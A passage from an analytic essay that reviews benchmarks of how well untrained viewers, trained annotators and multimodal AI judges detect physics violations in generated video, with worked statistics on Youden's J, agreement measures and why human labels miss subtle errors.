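The hit rates can still set an upper limit on how many physical violations people noticed, if anyone who notices one calls the clip generated. Let $h$ be the share of generated clips that people flag and $p$ the share that contain a violation. The share of those clips in which people noticed a violation, $n$, then satisfies

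$$n \le \min\left(1, \frac{h}{p}\right)$$

For the crisis reviewers, $h$ is 0.603. If every generated clip contained a violation, they noticed one in at most 60% of the clips. If 80% of the clips contained one, they noticed it in at most 75% of those, and if 60% or fewer did, they could have noticed it in all of them. They may also have noticed no violations, because they could have flagged every clip for its texture. Liang and colleagues did not ask about physics, so $p$ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues asked untrained viewers directly about physics, so there is no need to guess from answers about where a clip came from.

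## Multimodal models and people judging the same clips

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang et al., March 2026) asked 16 untrained viewers and ten multimodal models whether the same short clips looked physically realistic. The viewers did better than every model but still missed a large share of the faults. The clips with faults also differed from those without in ways other than their physics.

### The clips, the viewers and the judges

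The study started from 1,734 real third-person clips from WISA-80K, a collection of videos sorted into 17 phenomena of motion, heat and light, and 752 real first-person clips of people working in their kitchens. Five video generators (Wan 2.2, Kling 2.5, Sora 2, Hailuo 2.3 and Veo 3.1 Fast) each produced their own version of the event from the first frame of a real clip and a written description. Zhang and colleagues then removed the sound and gave all the clips the same shape and resolution.

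The viewing test drew on a sample of 1,500 of the real clips, keeping the 1,121 whose generated versions showed clear physical glitches. Viewers saw equal numbers of generated and real clips in random order, and never saw both versions of a scene. The clips lasted four to eight seconds, with the first 20 frames removed because generators often leave artefacts there. The viewers made more than 12,000 judgements. The pre-screening made their task easier than ordinary checking, since it should have excluded clips whose only error was subtle.

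The ten judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, three versions of Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash and Flash Lite), two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and Cosmos Reason 1 and 2, which NVIDIA built for reasoning about the physical world. All were available by January 2026. Each received the same short prompt and had to answer "realistic" or "unrealistic" and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

People scored a Youden's J of 0.249 to 0.371 on third-person clips, depending on the generator, and 0.484 to 0.618 on first-person clips. The best AI judges scored 0.191 and 0.098, respectively. With half of the clips faulty, people were right about 62–69% of the time on third-person clips and 74–81% on first-person clips, compared with about 60% and 55% for the best AI judges.

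Zhang and colleagues suggest that first-person clips are harder to generate because generators were trained on less footage of this kind and the camera moves. That would make the faults worse, which would explain why people caught more of them but not why the AI judges caught fewer.

### How many clear faults people let through

Zhang and colleagues write that untrained viewers "reliably detect" physical inconsistencies. For third-person clips, that is too generous. J fixes the sum of the miss rate $M$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

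$$M + F = 1 - J$$

For someone who guesses, the percentage of real clips wrongly flagged and the percentage of faulty clips passed add up to 100%. For the viewers, they added up to between 63% and 75% on third-person clips. If the viewers wrongly flagged 10% of the real clips, they passed 53–65% of the faulty ones, and if they wrongly flagged 20%, they passed 43–55%. To catch nine out of ten faults with a J of 0.371, they would have had to call more than half of the real clips unrealistic. That is unlikely, because they were told to flag only clear glitches.

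At a false-alarm rate of 10% on first-person clips, they would miss 28–42% of the faulty ones. That is much better, but it still leaves an engineer with many bad clips, and somebody had already found all of these faults obvious.

In third-person clips, viewers were most sensitive to faults in the motion of rigid objects and the bending of soft ones, and less sensitive to faults in optics and heat. In first-person clips, they did best with cutting, breaking and mixing, and worse with friction, heating and flowing liquids or grains. Their J was also higher for faster events.

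These results don't establish which kinds of violations people can see, because the violations were only labelled and nobody knows how large each error was. Viewers may have done better with solid objects because they understand solids well, or because generators make bigger mistakes with them.

### Physics, or just the look of generated video?

*PhysicalRealismBench*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, raises a more serious objection to the design of *Physion-Eval*. In *Physion-Eval*, every physically faulty clip is generated and every physically correct clip is real. The generated and real clips also differ in texture, lighting and camera movement, so a viewer could get a good J by calling clips unrealistic whenever they look artificial.

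The third-person results are compatible with this. When Shi and colleagues asked people which physical scenes were AI-generated, J was 0.33, within the 0.249 to 0.371 range that Zhang and colleagues found when they asked about physics. People who ignored the physics could have produced similar scores. The first-person scores are harder to explain this way, though generated first-person clips may also look more artificial.

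The objection also means that people's scores may be too low. A viewer who correctly judged that a clip was generated but showed nothing impossible would have scored a miss if the researchers had wrongly labelled it as faulty. The best control would be to include generated clips with correct physics among the faulty ones.

### What trained annotators found

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 90 people with science or engineering degrees, trained them in six sessions and had them search the generated clips for faults. Two annotators worked on each clip separately, and one of 38 senior annotators settled their disagreements. Annotators could play clips in slow motion. For each fault, they recorded its time to a tenth of a second, its category, its severity and an explanation of what was physically wrong, producing 10,990 written explanations in total.

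The annotators found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Among third-person clips, the share ranged from 73.8% for Kling 2.5 to 93.1% for Hailuo 2.3. Among first-person clips, Wan 2.2 had the lowest share at 83.5%, and Kling 2.5 had glitches in 96.4%.

These percentages don't exactly measure physical impossibility. One of the most common categories in both views was "temporal coherence breakdown", in which an object's texture or fine detail changes abruptly between frames. A flickering wood grain is physically wrong in a strict sense, but it matters less to a robot than a cup that vanishes. The annotators also judged only generated clips, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. People trained to find faults who know that every clip is generated will probably report some faults that aren't there.

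The true share of clips with an error could equally be higher. Three people with slow-motion playback will catch faults that a casual viewer misses, but all three may fail to notice a ball falling as if gravity were 80% of Earth's.

### Judges that call almost everything realistic

The judges failed mainly because they rarely flagged anything. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74.4% of the faulty third-person clips and more than 90.1% of the first-person ones. Zhang and colleagues saw this tendency across the judges, even when objects passed through one another or reversed direction for no reason.

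A judge like this must get a low J, because J can't exceed the hit rate. It may still be able to tell faulty clips from sound ones but have too strict a threshold for flagging them. Suppose that a judge flags 10% of faulty clips and 1% of sound ones, for a J of 0.09. If the oddness it detects follows two bell curves of equal width, one for faulty clips and one for sound ones, as in the standard model of signal detection theory, then lowering its threshold to the best point would raise J to about 0.40, higher than people scored on third-person clips.

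One way to tell these apart is to have judges give scores instead of verdicts and calculate the AUC, the chance that a judge rates a random clip without faults as more plausible than a random faulty one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the criterion doesn't affect it. *PhysicsLENS* (October 2026) did this with ten open-weight models on 439 human-labelled clips. Many of the models were near chance when asked only whether a video was physically plausible, so reluctance isn't the main problem for those models. They did better with targeted questions, which suggests that judges can do better than they do with a broad prompt like the one in *Physion-Eval*.

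AI judges that do report a fault often get its timing wrong. In one clip, a block of ice sprays water for no visible reason and later grows while it melts. The human annotators recorded both events, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a different time and blamed a shadow that, according to Zhang and colleagues, did not exist. In another clip, a press flattens two basketballs, which shatter instead of springing back. The annotators timed the fault at 2.7 to 5.8 seconds, while Gemini 3.0 Pro timed it at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

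Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges reach a coarse verdict early and then invent an explanation to fit it. That seems right for the ice, but some of their other examples are weaker evidence. They count Gemini's statement that a cucumber under a press "instantly teleports into a pre-diced state" as a hallucination, yet their own annotators reported that the cucumber splits into four equal sections. Gemini gave the whole clip as the time of the fault, which doesn't help locate it, but it seems to have detected a real fault. These are also selected examples, so they don't show how often a judge's explanation is wrong.

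Reka's benchmark has 250 pairs of simulated clips. The clips in a pair are identical except that one contains a single violation of physics, such as an object that vanishes or starts moving without a push. A judge gets credit only if it names the broken law, the right object and the right stretch of frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 score of 39.5%, which combines the share of violations a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, judges often answered that it had left the scene, even if it had not been moving outwards.

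Reka says any person would catch these events immediately, but it doesn't report testing people, and its announcement still has placeholders for some of the model scores. The pairing does avoid the objection to *Physion-Eval*, because a judge can't find the violation just by recognising that a video is generated.

### Why more frames did not help

Judges usually receive a sample of a clip's frames rather than all of them, and a sparse sample can leave out a fall entirely. At two frames per second, the samples are half a second apart. In half a second, a ball falls

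$$h=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 9.81\times 0.5^2\approx 1.23\text{ m}$$

If someone lets go of the ball at the moment of one sample, it lands at the moment of the next, so the judge gets one picture of the ball in the hand and one of it on the floor. A one-metre drop would take less time than the gap between two samples.

With different timing, one sample will catch the ball in mid-air, but the judge can't work out the strength of gravity from one position. A ball 40 cm below the hand has been falling for 0.29 seconds at Earth's gravity or 0.37 seconds at 60% of it, and the judge can't tell which because no sample shows the moment of release.

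At ten frames per second, about five samples fall within the half-second drop. The distance between successive positions then grows by 9.8 cm each time at Earth's gravity and by 5.9 cm at 60%, so the sampled frames contain evidence of the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested clips from two generators at different frame rates. Scores did not rise sharply with the frame rate, which suggests that sparse sampling is not the main obstacle. The table shows J as a percentage.

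| Overseer | Third-person, Kling 2.5 | First-person, Veo 3.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 1 frame per second | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 5 frames per second | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 10 frames per second | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2, 12 frames | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, 24 frames | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2, 48 frames | 2.6 | 2.6 |

For a clip of four to eight seconds, 48 frames is 6 to 12 per second, which is plenty for most of the glitches that people noticed. Gemini's highest score on third-person clips came at one frame per second, but I would not read much into this because the scores were all low and the differences small.

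Sending a judge more frames doesn't guarantee that it uses them all. Reka printed a random number on every frame of a video and asked a model to list the numbers. The model listed between 80% and 100% of them. It listed all of them when it received the same frames as separate images, so the numbers were legible. It also listed all of them from the video when they ran in order, presumably by filling in the ones it had skipped. A judge that skips frames could easily miss an event that lasts only one. But a judge that skips a fifth of the frames should still see a basketball shatter over three seconds, so skipped frames can't be the only reason judges miss impossible events.

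In another Reka experiment, AI judges became substantially better at detecting disappearances and unexplained movements when the prompt included each object's position in every frame as text. The judges apparently had enough physical knowledge to spot the errors from coordinates but did not get equivalent information from the pictures.

This would also explain why extra reasoning barely helped. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with and without extended written reasoning before the answer. J rose by about two percentage points at most. For example, Opus 4.5 went from 0.0 to 2.0 on third-person clips from Veo, while people scored 35.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning happens in language and can't recover a detail that the model's visual component never passed on.

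### Violations put in on purpose

When an AI judge disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong. Clips constructed to show a violation avoid this problem because the correct answer is known in advance. Some of the oldest tests of this kind borrow their method from research on infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. *IntPhys* (2018) applied the idea to machines by having them rate the plausibility of simple animations of possible and impossible events.

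People found that test surprisingly hard. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that, for events in plain view, their error rates were 18% when objects vanished or appeared, 22% when objects changed shape, and 28% when objects jumped from one place to another. For events behind a screen, the rates were 30%, 30%, and 47%. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so people could barely tell when an object had jumped while it was hidden.

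*IntPhys 2* (2025) replaced the simple animations with complex virtual scenes. The violations again concern whether objects persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and stay solid. According to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), the new clips have moving shadows, natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera. People judged the clips almost perfectly this time, while most models scored at the chance level of 50%. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested three families of open models from 2024 and early 2025 (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5), and the best result was 52%.

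Across the two tests, people can be close to perfect or close to guessing on violations of the same principles, depending on how the clip presents them, so quoting one human baseline for "impossible events" would be misleading. The violations in *IntPhys 2* are also large, so they do not show how well people or AI judges notice a fall that is merely too slow.

### Comparing two objects in one clip

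A test published in September 2026 comes closer to graded errors. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, used scenes with two objects that obey the same law, so that the motion of one determines what the other should do. If one ball drops from four times the height of another, it should take twice as long to land:

$$\frac{h_1}{h_2}=\left(\frac{t_1}{t_2}\right)^2$$

This holds at any scale and playback speed. The drawback is that a clip in which both balls fall at 60% of Earth's gravity passes the test.

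For each of the benchmark's eight phenomena, Thozhiyoor and colleagues used a physics simulator to make physically correct clips and clips that break the rule. They avoided AI-generated violations because these often contain visual artefacts that could reveal the answer. The judges also saw real recordings. They had to answer "pass" or "fail", and the prompt told them what to check, such as how long the two balls took to reach the ground. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

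| Phenomenon | What goes wrong in the faulty clip | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-4B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | Fall times don't match the heights | 64.4 | 48.9 | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| Bouncing | Identical balls rebound by different proportions | 59.4 | 43.9 | 58.8 | 46.0 |
| Sliding | Blocks of different mass arrive at different times | 84.0 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 46.7 |
| Rolling | A hollow cylinder beats a solid one | 46.5 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
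| Launching | The ball from the higher start lands nearer | 66.5 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| Collision | The ball with more momentum moves its block less | 55.6 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 41.1 |
| Spring | The lighter block stretches its spring further | 89.5 | 84.3 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Pendulum | The longer pendulum swings faster | 62.6 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Average | | 66.1 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 50.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best average, 66.1%, which the paper's abstract gives as 67%. If half the clips were faulty, 66.1% corresponds to a J of 0.32. The other three models, all current in early 2026, scored close to chance. In both families the larger model did worse, especially on the sliding blocks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34 points lower than Flash.

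Both Gemini models did well with springs, possibly because a light block that hangs lower than a heavy one is visible in a single frame. That can't fully explain the result, because the landing points of two balls are also visible in a single frame, and scores on those clips were much lower.

Some wrong answers may come from not knowing the physics. The prompt for the cylinders gives them the same mass and radius, but the judge has to work out that the solid one should win. A judge could follow the race correctly and still give the wrong verdict. *Principia* has no human scores, and I suspect that people would struggle with some of these clips too. The students in Padova set a polystyrene ball to fall much more slowly than a wooden one. Someone with the same expectation might accept a clip in which the heavier block slides down first and reject the correct one, in which the blocks arrive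 together.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, on six video generators that continued a real first frame. A tracking program measured the two objects, and for most phenomena the score was

$$S = 1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are two quantities that should be equal. If two sliding blocks should arrive together but take 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, $S$ is 0.8. For launches and collisions, where the rule predicts only which object goes further, the score was the share of clips with the right order. Clips in which the objects did not even move in roughly the right direction got zero.

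The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 had the highest average score, 0.419, followed by Google's Omni (0.409) and Veo 3.1 (0.379). The smaller Wan model and the two Cosmos models scored 0.21 or less. Real recordings scored between 0.88 and 1, so measurement error explains little of the generators' shortfall. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, so an overseer who judged clips by how good they look would learn almost nothing about whether they follow these rules.

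### Judges from autumn 2026

Most of these AI judges are now old, and newer ones can be very good at finding a single gross violation. *Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) studied video world models that a user steers like a video game. Given a command to walk into a wall, these models often generate a walk straight through it or make the wall disappear. Several people labelled 269 clips generated from such commands, and the majority found a violation in 44.

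Claude Opus 5.5 caught 91% of the violations, and 78% of the clips it flagged contained one. That works out to 40 hits and about 11 false alarms among the 225 clips without violations, for a J of roughly 0.86. GPT-6 Astra caught 81% with about three false alarms, for a J of roughly 0.80. Two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, caught 55% and 59%.

These scores are far above the 0.191 and 0.098 in *Physion-Eval*, but newer models account for only part of the difference. The judges in the wall test had to look for only one kind of violation, and it filled much of the picture. The correct answers also came from people, so a clip would count as free of violations if most of them missed the one it contained. As a check, Dai and colleagues reconstructed the walker's path in another set of clips and compared it with the simulator's map. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both agreed closely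 with that measurement (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Broader tests from the same months are less encouraging. *RoboJudge* (2026) reports that AI judges, including leading general-purpose models, still agree poorly with people about physical interactions in generated robot video. In *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), three people answered 7,720 questions about motion, geometry and physics in computer-generated clips and got 91.2% right. The best model got 61.1%, and spotting violations was among the weakest skills.

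The models in that test did use motion. Two of the stronger ones scored about ten percentage points lower when the researchers shuffled the frames, which would not happen if they were judging from isolated pictures. But a model can use motion to answer a question about what happened without measuring it well enough to reject a fall as too slow. The wall test did not require that precision, because the models only had to tell whether someone walked through a wall.

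## What agreement between annotators and judges shows

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people. They measure agreement in several ways, and a judge can score very well on one measure and badly on another. All of these measures treat the human answer as correct, which is a problem for physical errors that people tend to miss.

### What the common statistics measure

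Pairwise agreement compares two annotators on two clips made from the same prompt. Each annotator picks the better clip, or rates both so that researchers can work out which one scored higher. The statistic is the share of such pairs on which both annotators favour the same clip, and guessing gives 50%. Suppose each annotator independently picks the clip that most people would favour with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability

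$$A = q^2+(1-q)^2$$

An agreement of 73% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.84. That is fairly high, but the clip that most people favour may still have worse physics.

Rank correlation compares two rankings of the same generators. Researchers average all the scores for each generator, once using people's scores and once using the judge's, and then calculate Spearman's coefficient:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

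Here $n$ is the number of generators and $d_i$ is the difference between generator $i$'s two ranks. The formula does not include individual clips. Identical rankings give $\rho = 1$. With eight generators, $\rho$ is still 0.905 if every generator swaps places with a neighbour.

Per-clip correlation compares the judge's score with the human score for each clip, so it comes closest to what an engineer needs when deciding whether to use a particular clip. But it ignores constant offsets, so a judge that scores every clip one point too high can still have a perfect correlation.

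Average bias is the difference between the judge's average score and the human average, usually given as a percentage of the human average. Scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low.

### A judge that is wrong about half the clips

Suppose three generators produce 20 clips each, and a judge passes or flags every clip.

| Generator | Sound clips | Faulty clips | Sound clips passed | Faulty clips passed | Total passed |
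|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For each generator, the number of clips the judge passes equals the number that are sound, so its average bias is zero and it ranks the generators perfectly. But it misjudges 10 of the 20 clips from each generator. Across all generators, it flags 15 of the 30 faulty clips and 15 of the 30 sound ones, so its Youden's J and its per-clip correlation are both zero. Using it to filter generator A's clips would raise the share of faulty ones from a quarter to a third.

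A real judge could come close to this by recognising each generator's visual style. If it passed a random 75% of the clips from A, 50% from B and 25% from C, it would on average show no bias and rank the generators correctly, but it would be wrong about 42% of the clips. Its J would be zero among clips from any one generator, but 0.17 over all 60 clips because it would flag more clips from the worse generators.

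### How PhyGround collected its ratings

In *PhyGround* (May 2026), Lin, Akbari and colleagues reported what they believe is the largest group of annotators for any benchmark of physics in generated video. Eight generators each made one clip for each of 250 prompts with starting images, for a total of 2,000 clips. Each prompt described the expected outcome, such as a ball rolling off a table and falling, so that a generator could not avoid the physical event.

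The researchers recruited 459 annotators at North American universities, including 35 graduate students who had taken university physics. After a short training module, each person rated about 13 clips from 1 to 5. They rated how well the clip followed the prompt, whether events happened in a plausible order and whether objects persisted, and then two to four of 13 physical laws:

- **Solids:** gravity, inertia, momentum, impenetrability, collision response and material properties.
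- **Liquids:** buoyancy, displacement, flow, contact with boundaries and continuity.
- **Light:** reflection and shadow.

Lin and colleagues then removed 107 annotators, most often for giving nearly the same rating throughout. They counted strong disagreement with other annotators against someone only if there were other signs of carelessness. This rule is sensible because a person who notices errors that others miss will also disagree with them. The remaining 352 people had completed 4,576 annotations, or about 2.3 per clip.

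No generator averaged above 3.3 out of 5. Scores were lowest for solids (2.79), higher for liquids (3.08) and highest for light (3.24). Generators may be worse at solids, or viewers may notice fewer errors in liquids and reflections. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ratings alone.

The researchers tested whether the ranking was stable by repeatedly splitting the annotators into two random halves and ranking the generators from each half's judgments. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 for the overall score and 0.91 for physics. Pairwise agreement between individual annotators was only 73% for the overall score and 74.5% for physics.

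These figures are compatible because each half supplied nearly 290 annotations per generator, and individual differences mostly cancel out in an average that large. The ranking can therefore be stable even though one person's rating of one clip is unreliable.

### How far the judges were from the human ratings

Lin and colleagues also trained a judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the human ratings for seven of the generators. They tested it and several other models on clips from the eighth, Veo 3.1. For each law or general quality, they took the absolute difference between the judge's average score and the human average, then averaged these differences. The table shows the results when judges gave only a score and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

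| Judge | Bias, score only | Bias, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PhyJudge-9B | 3.3% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 31.6% | 41.7% |

A judge that never looked at the clips and always gave the average human score for the other seven generators would have had a bias of roughly 15% on the Veo clips, similar to that of Opus 4.7 and Gemini. PhyJudge had a much lower bias, so it must have picked up something about the Veo clips. It might only have learned that they look better than most. With only one held-out generator, it is also hard to know how well the result would carry over to others.

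Errors can also cancel out in these figures. Gemini's overall scores were on average only 6.3% too low, far less than its 16.6% bias, because its high averages on some qualities offset low ones on others. Errors can also cancel out between clips within a single law, and the 3.3% figure for PhyJudge would not show this. Lin and colleagues give 13 examples, chosen because PhyJudge was close to people on the law in question, but some of its other ratings for the same clips are far off. For a clip of a chef pouring liquid into a pot, people rated the liquid's contact with boundaries 4.0, and PhyJudge rated it 1.

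Written reasoning made Opus 4.7 much more lenient. Its overall scores went from 14.5% too high to 34.3% too high. Gemini's bias barely changed.

Asking Gemini specific questions about each physical law reduced its bias from 29.0% to 16.6%. For gravity, for example, the prompt asked whether any heavy object drifted down "unrealistically slowly". Gemini's average score for liquids rose from 1.86 to 3.29, close to the human average of 3.57, so the questions mainly made it less harsh. This does not establish that it got more individual clips right.

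The questions did not help every judge. Adding them raised bias on the physical laws from 7.8% to 10.0% for Opus 4.7 and from 29.8% to 35.0% for the smaller Qwen model. PhyJudge benefited from them, as a version trained without the questions had a higher overall bias of 8.9%.

Gemini judged clips more harshly in *PhyGround* than in *Physion-Eval*, where an earlier version called most faulty clips realistic. In one *PhyGround* clip, a teapot turns on a rotating base in front of a mirror. People rated the reflection 4.7 and the shadow 4.3 on average, while Gemini rated both 1. Gemini wrote that when the real spout pointed towards the mirror, the reflected spout pointed away from it.

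Lin and colleagues conclude that the clip is physically possible and that Gemini misread it. They are probably right, since judges often describe things that are not in a clip. But Gemini applied a correct rule, that when a spout points at a flat mirror, its reflection points back at the mirror from the other side. If Gemini had described the clip accurately, the human annotators would have been wrong, and the bias score would still have counted against Gemini.

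### Figures from other benchmarks

Lin and colleagues compare their 73% agreement with 75–80% in *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and 70% in *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025). *WorldModelBench* calculated pairwise agreement from total scores that also covered image quality and how well a clip followed instructions. *VideoPhy-2* does not define its measure of agreement. If it counts matching ratings of single clips, guessing would not give 50%, and the comparison would mean little.

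Bansal and colleagues compared their trained judge's physics scores with human scores for each clip. On new prompts, the correlation was 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. The correlation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.11. These correlations are low partly because the human scores are noisy, as each was an average of only three ratings.

An older judge, VideoCon-Physics, was right 75.6% of the time about whether a *VideoPhy-2* clip both followed its prompt and had plausible physics. But its F1 score for finding the clips that met both standards was only 2.6 out of 100. It must have rejected almost every clip, and its accuracy looked good because most clips did fail. *VideoPhy* (2024), which introduced the judge, had reported that it worked on unfamiliar generators and concluded that it was reliable for evaluating future ones.

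In *WorldModelBench*, the judge that Li and colleagues trained also matched people more closely on average scores than on individual answers. Its average scores for 14 generators differed from the human scores by about 4% on average, and by less than 7% in every case. On individual questions about physical laws, it was wrong 24% of the time, or 30% when it wrote out its reasoning. People reported a violation in about 17% of their answers to these questions. If the test clips had a similar share of violations, a judge that always answered "no violation" would have made fewer mistakes.

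*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) asked seven annotators which of two clips they preferred overall, but did not ask about physics specifically. Annotators agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. One of them, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from differences between people.

An AI judge ranked the six generators in the same order as the annotators did. But a weighted combination of its scores, fitted to some of the human votes, predicted only 62.6% of the remaining votes. In another test, on 20 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored clips about one point lower than Gemini 3 Flash on a five-point scale, yet both models ranked the generators in the same order. A judge's bias therefore does not show how well it ranks generators.

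*Benchmarking Scientific Understanding and Reasoning for Video Generation using VideoScience-Bench* (Hu, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a "strong correlation" with human assessments, which is also a rank correlation, over seven generators. It was 0.89 for the basic judge and 0.96 when the judge had a checklist for each prompt. Two rankings of seven generators have a correlation of 0.96 when they differ only by swapping one pair of neighbours. Even with the checklist, the judge scored the realism of motion 0.27 too high and the expected scientific outcome 0.20 too low, on a scale from 0 to 1. These errors would partly cancel in a combined score.

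The percentage of matching answers is easier to interpret when corrected for chance. In *AxE* (2026), a judge of events in generated clips gave the same answer as people in 87% of 578 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. Together, these figures imply that about 54% of answers would have matched by chance.

The table shows what the main figures compare.

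| Source | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 73% | Two annotators' preferences, worked out from total scores |
| Li and colleagues | 70% | Two annotators' preferences, worked out from total scores |
| Inbasekar and colleagues | 66.9% | Two annotators' direct choices between clips |
| Bansal and colleagues | 75–80% | Annotators' answers, by an undefined measure |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.91 | Physics rankings of eight generators by two halves of the annotators |
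| Hu and colleagues | 0.89–0.96 | Rankings of seven generators by a judge and by experts |
| Bansal and colleagues | 0.37 | A judge's and people's physics scores for each clip |
| Lin and colleagues | 3.3% | A judge's and people's average scores for one generator |

The top five rows do not involve a judge. Only the correlation of 0.37 measures how well a judge can tell one clip from another, and it is the weakest result in the table.

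### Why human labels cannot certify a judge on small errors

Even a high correlation per clip would not show that a judge reliably notices errors, because the judge is scored against people's labels. If people miss an error, a judge that catches it scores lower than one that also misses it.

Suppose that a share $h$ of viewers notice a certain error and that a judge detects it with probability $d$. If the two are independent, the judge agrees with a randomly chosen viewer with probability

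$$A = dh+(1-d)(1-h)$$

When $h$ is below one half, $A$ falls as $d$ rises. In the virtual-reality experiment, viewers judged a ball moving under half of Earth's gravity to be unnatural in about a third of their answers. A perfect judge of such clips would agree with viewers about 33% of the time, while a judge that never noticed the error would agree about 67% of the time.

Taking a majority vote makes this worse. With three independent viewers per clip, the majority would flag the half-gravity ball 26% of the time. With 25 viewers, it would do so only 4% of the time, and a perfect judge would be marked wrong on nearly every clip. People flag any sub-threshold error on fewer than half of viewings by definition, so adding viewers makes the majority more likely to miss it.

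Training PhyJudge on human labels, like testing it on them, rewards it for predicting what people would say, including when they would overlook something. Its low bias is evidence that it can estimate how strictly people will rate a new generator's clips on average, but not that it would notice a fall at 80% of Earth's gravity.

*PhyGround* also deliberately left out subtle errors. Lin and colleagues kept a prompt only if viewers could see immediately whether the expected outcome had occurred, without expertise or frame-by-frame analysis. They did not ask annotators to estimate physical quantities. These choices make the ratings more consistent, but a video of a slightly slow fall could easily get full marks for gravity.

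One of their examples suggests that people can accept a large error too. The prompt describes a steel ball bearing that rolls into another, "both ceasing motion". If the second ball was at rest and had the same mass, it should have rolled away at nearly the speed of the first. If both stopped on contact, almost all the momentum vanished. People rated the collision 4.7 and the momentum 4.3. Gemini gave both a 1, partly because the clip violated conservation of momentum. PhyJudge gave them 5 and 3, respectively.

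Lin and colleagues present this as a case of Gemini scoring too harshly. Gemini also cited an "unrealistic transformation" that may not have happened, so its judgement about the momentum may have been right for a bad reason. Either way, PhyJudge scored better because it agreed with people about an outcome that, as the prompt describes it, looks impossible.

Human labels are still the right standard for some purposes, such as film-making, where people mostly need to know what an audience will notice. They also work well for gross violations that nearly everyone sees, such as a person walking through a wall. But the same agreement figures are less reliable when engineers use them to approve clips for training or testing a robot, because errors that no viewer would notice can affect the robot.

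### When averaging many annotators helps

The best reply to this argument is that a group can detect an error that most of its members miss. If people flag clips with such an error even slightly more often than clips without one, averaging enough judgments will reveal the difference.

The virtual ball is a good example. About 33% of answers called it unnatural at half gravity, and about 17% did so at the correct gravity. A majority vote would usually pass both. But a researcher could instead flag any clip that more than 25% of viewers call unnatural. With $N$ independent viewers, the share who flag a clip varies by chance with a standard error of

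$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the long-run share. With 90 viewers, this rule would miss about 5% of the half-gravity clips and wrongly flag about 2% of the correct ones. Individually, these viewers have a J of only 0.17. Together they would reach about 0.93.

*PhyGround* provides some evidence that averaging removes noise. When Lin and colleagues used only 10 randomly chosen annotators, the generators' scores differed from the full group's by about 0.29 points. With 100 annotators, the difference was about 0.08. This is close to what independent errors would produce, since the error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of annotators. However, Lin and colleagues measured the difference from the full group's average, so it would not include an error shared by the whole group. Comparing two halves of the group would not reveal such an error either,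 because both halves would make it.

Averaging can recover a weak signal about a single clip only if many viewers rate it and researchers keep the share who objected. Most datasets meet neither condition. *PhyGround* has about 2.3 annotations per clip after filtering. Bansal and colleagues averaged three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number, so a clip rated 4, 5 and 5 gets a 5, and the final score doesn't show the one viewer's objection.

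An AI judge trained on thousands of clips might still learn from the few that enough annotators objected to, and become more accurate than any single annotator. This would work only if annotators objected more often to clips with real errors, and researchers need clips whose errors they already know to check that.

Viewers' mistakes must also be largely independent. If the same splash or camera movement distracts everyone, adding viewers helps much less. When the answers of any two viewers to clips with the same physical error have a correlation of $r$, the effective number of independent viewers is

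$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

If viewers' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, 90 viewers provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more viewers can never raise that above ten. Reviewers of the crisis footage described earlier did share errors. Clips that had fooled three reviewers fooled two new ones far more often than expected by chance.

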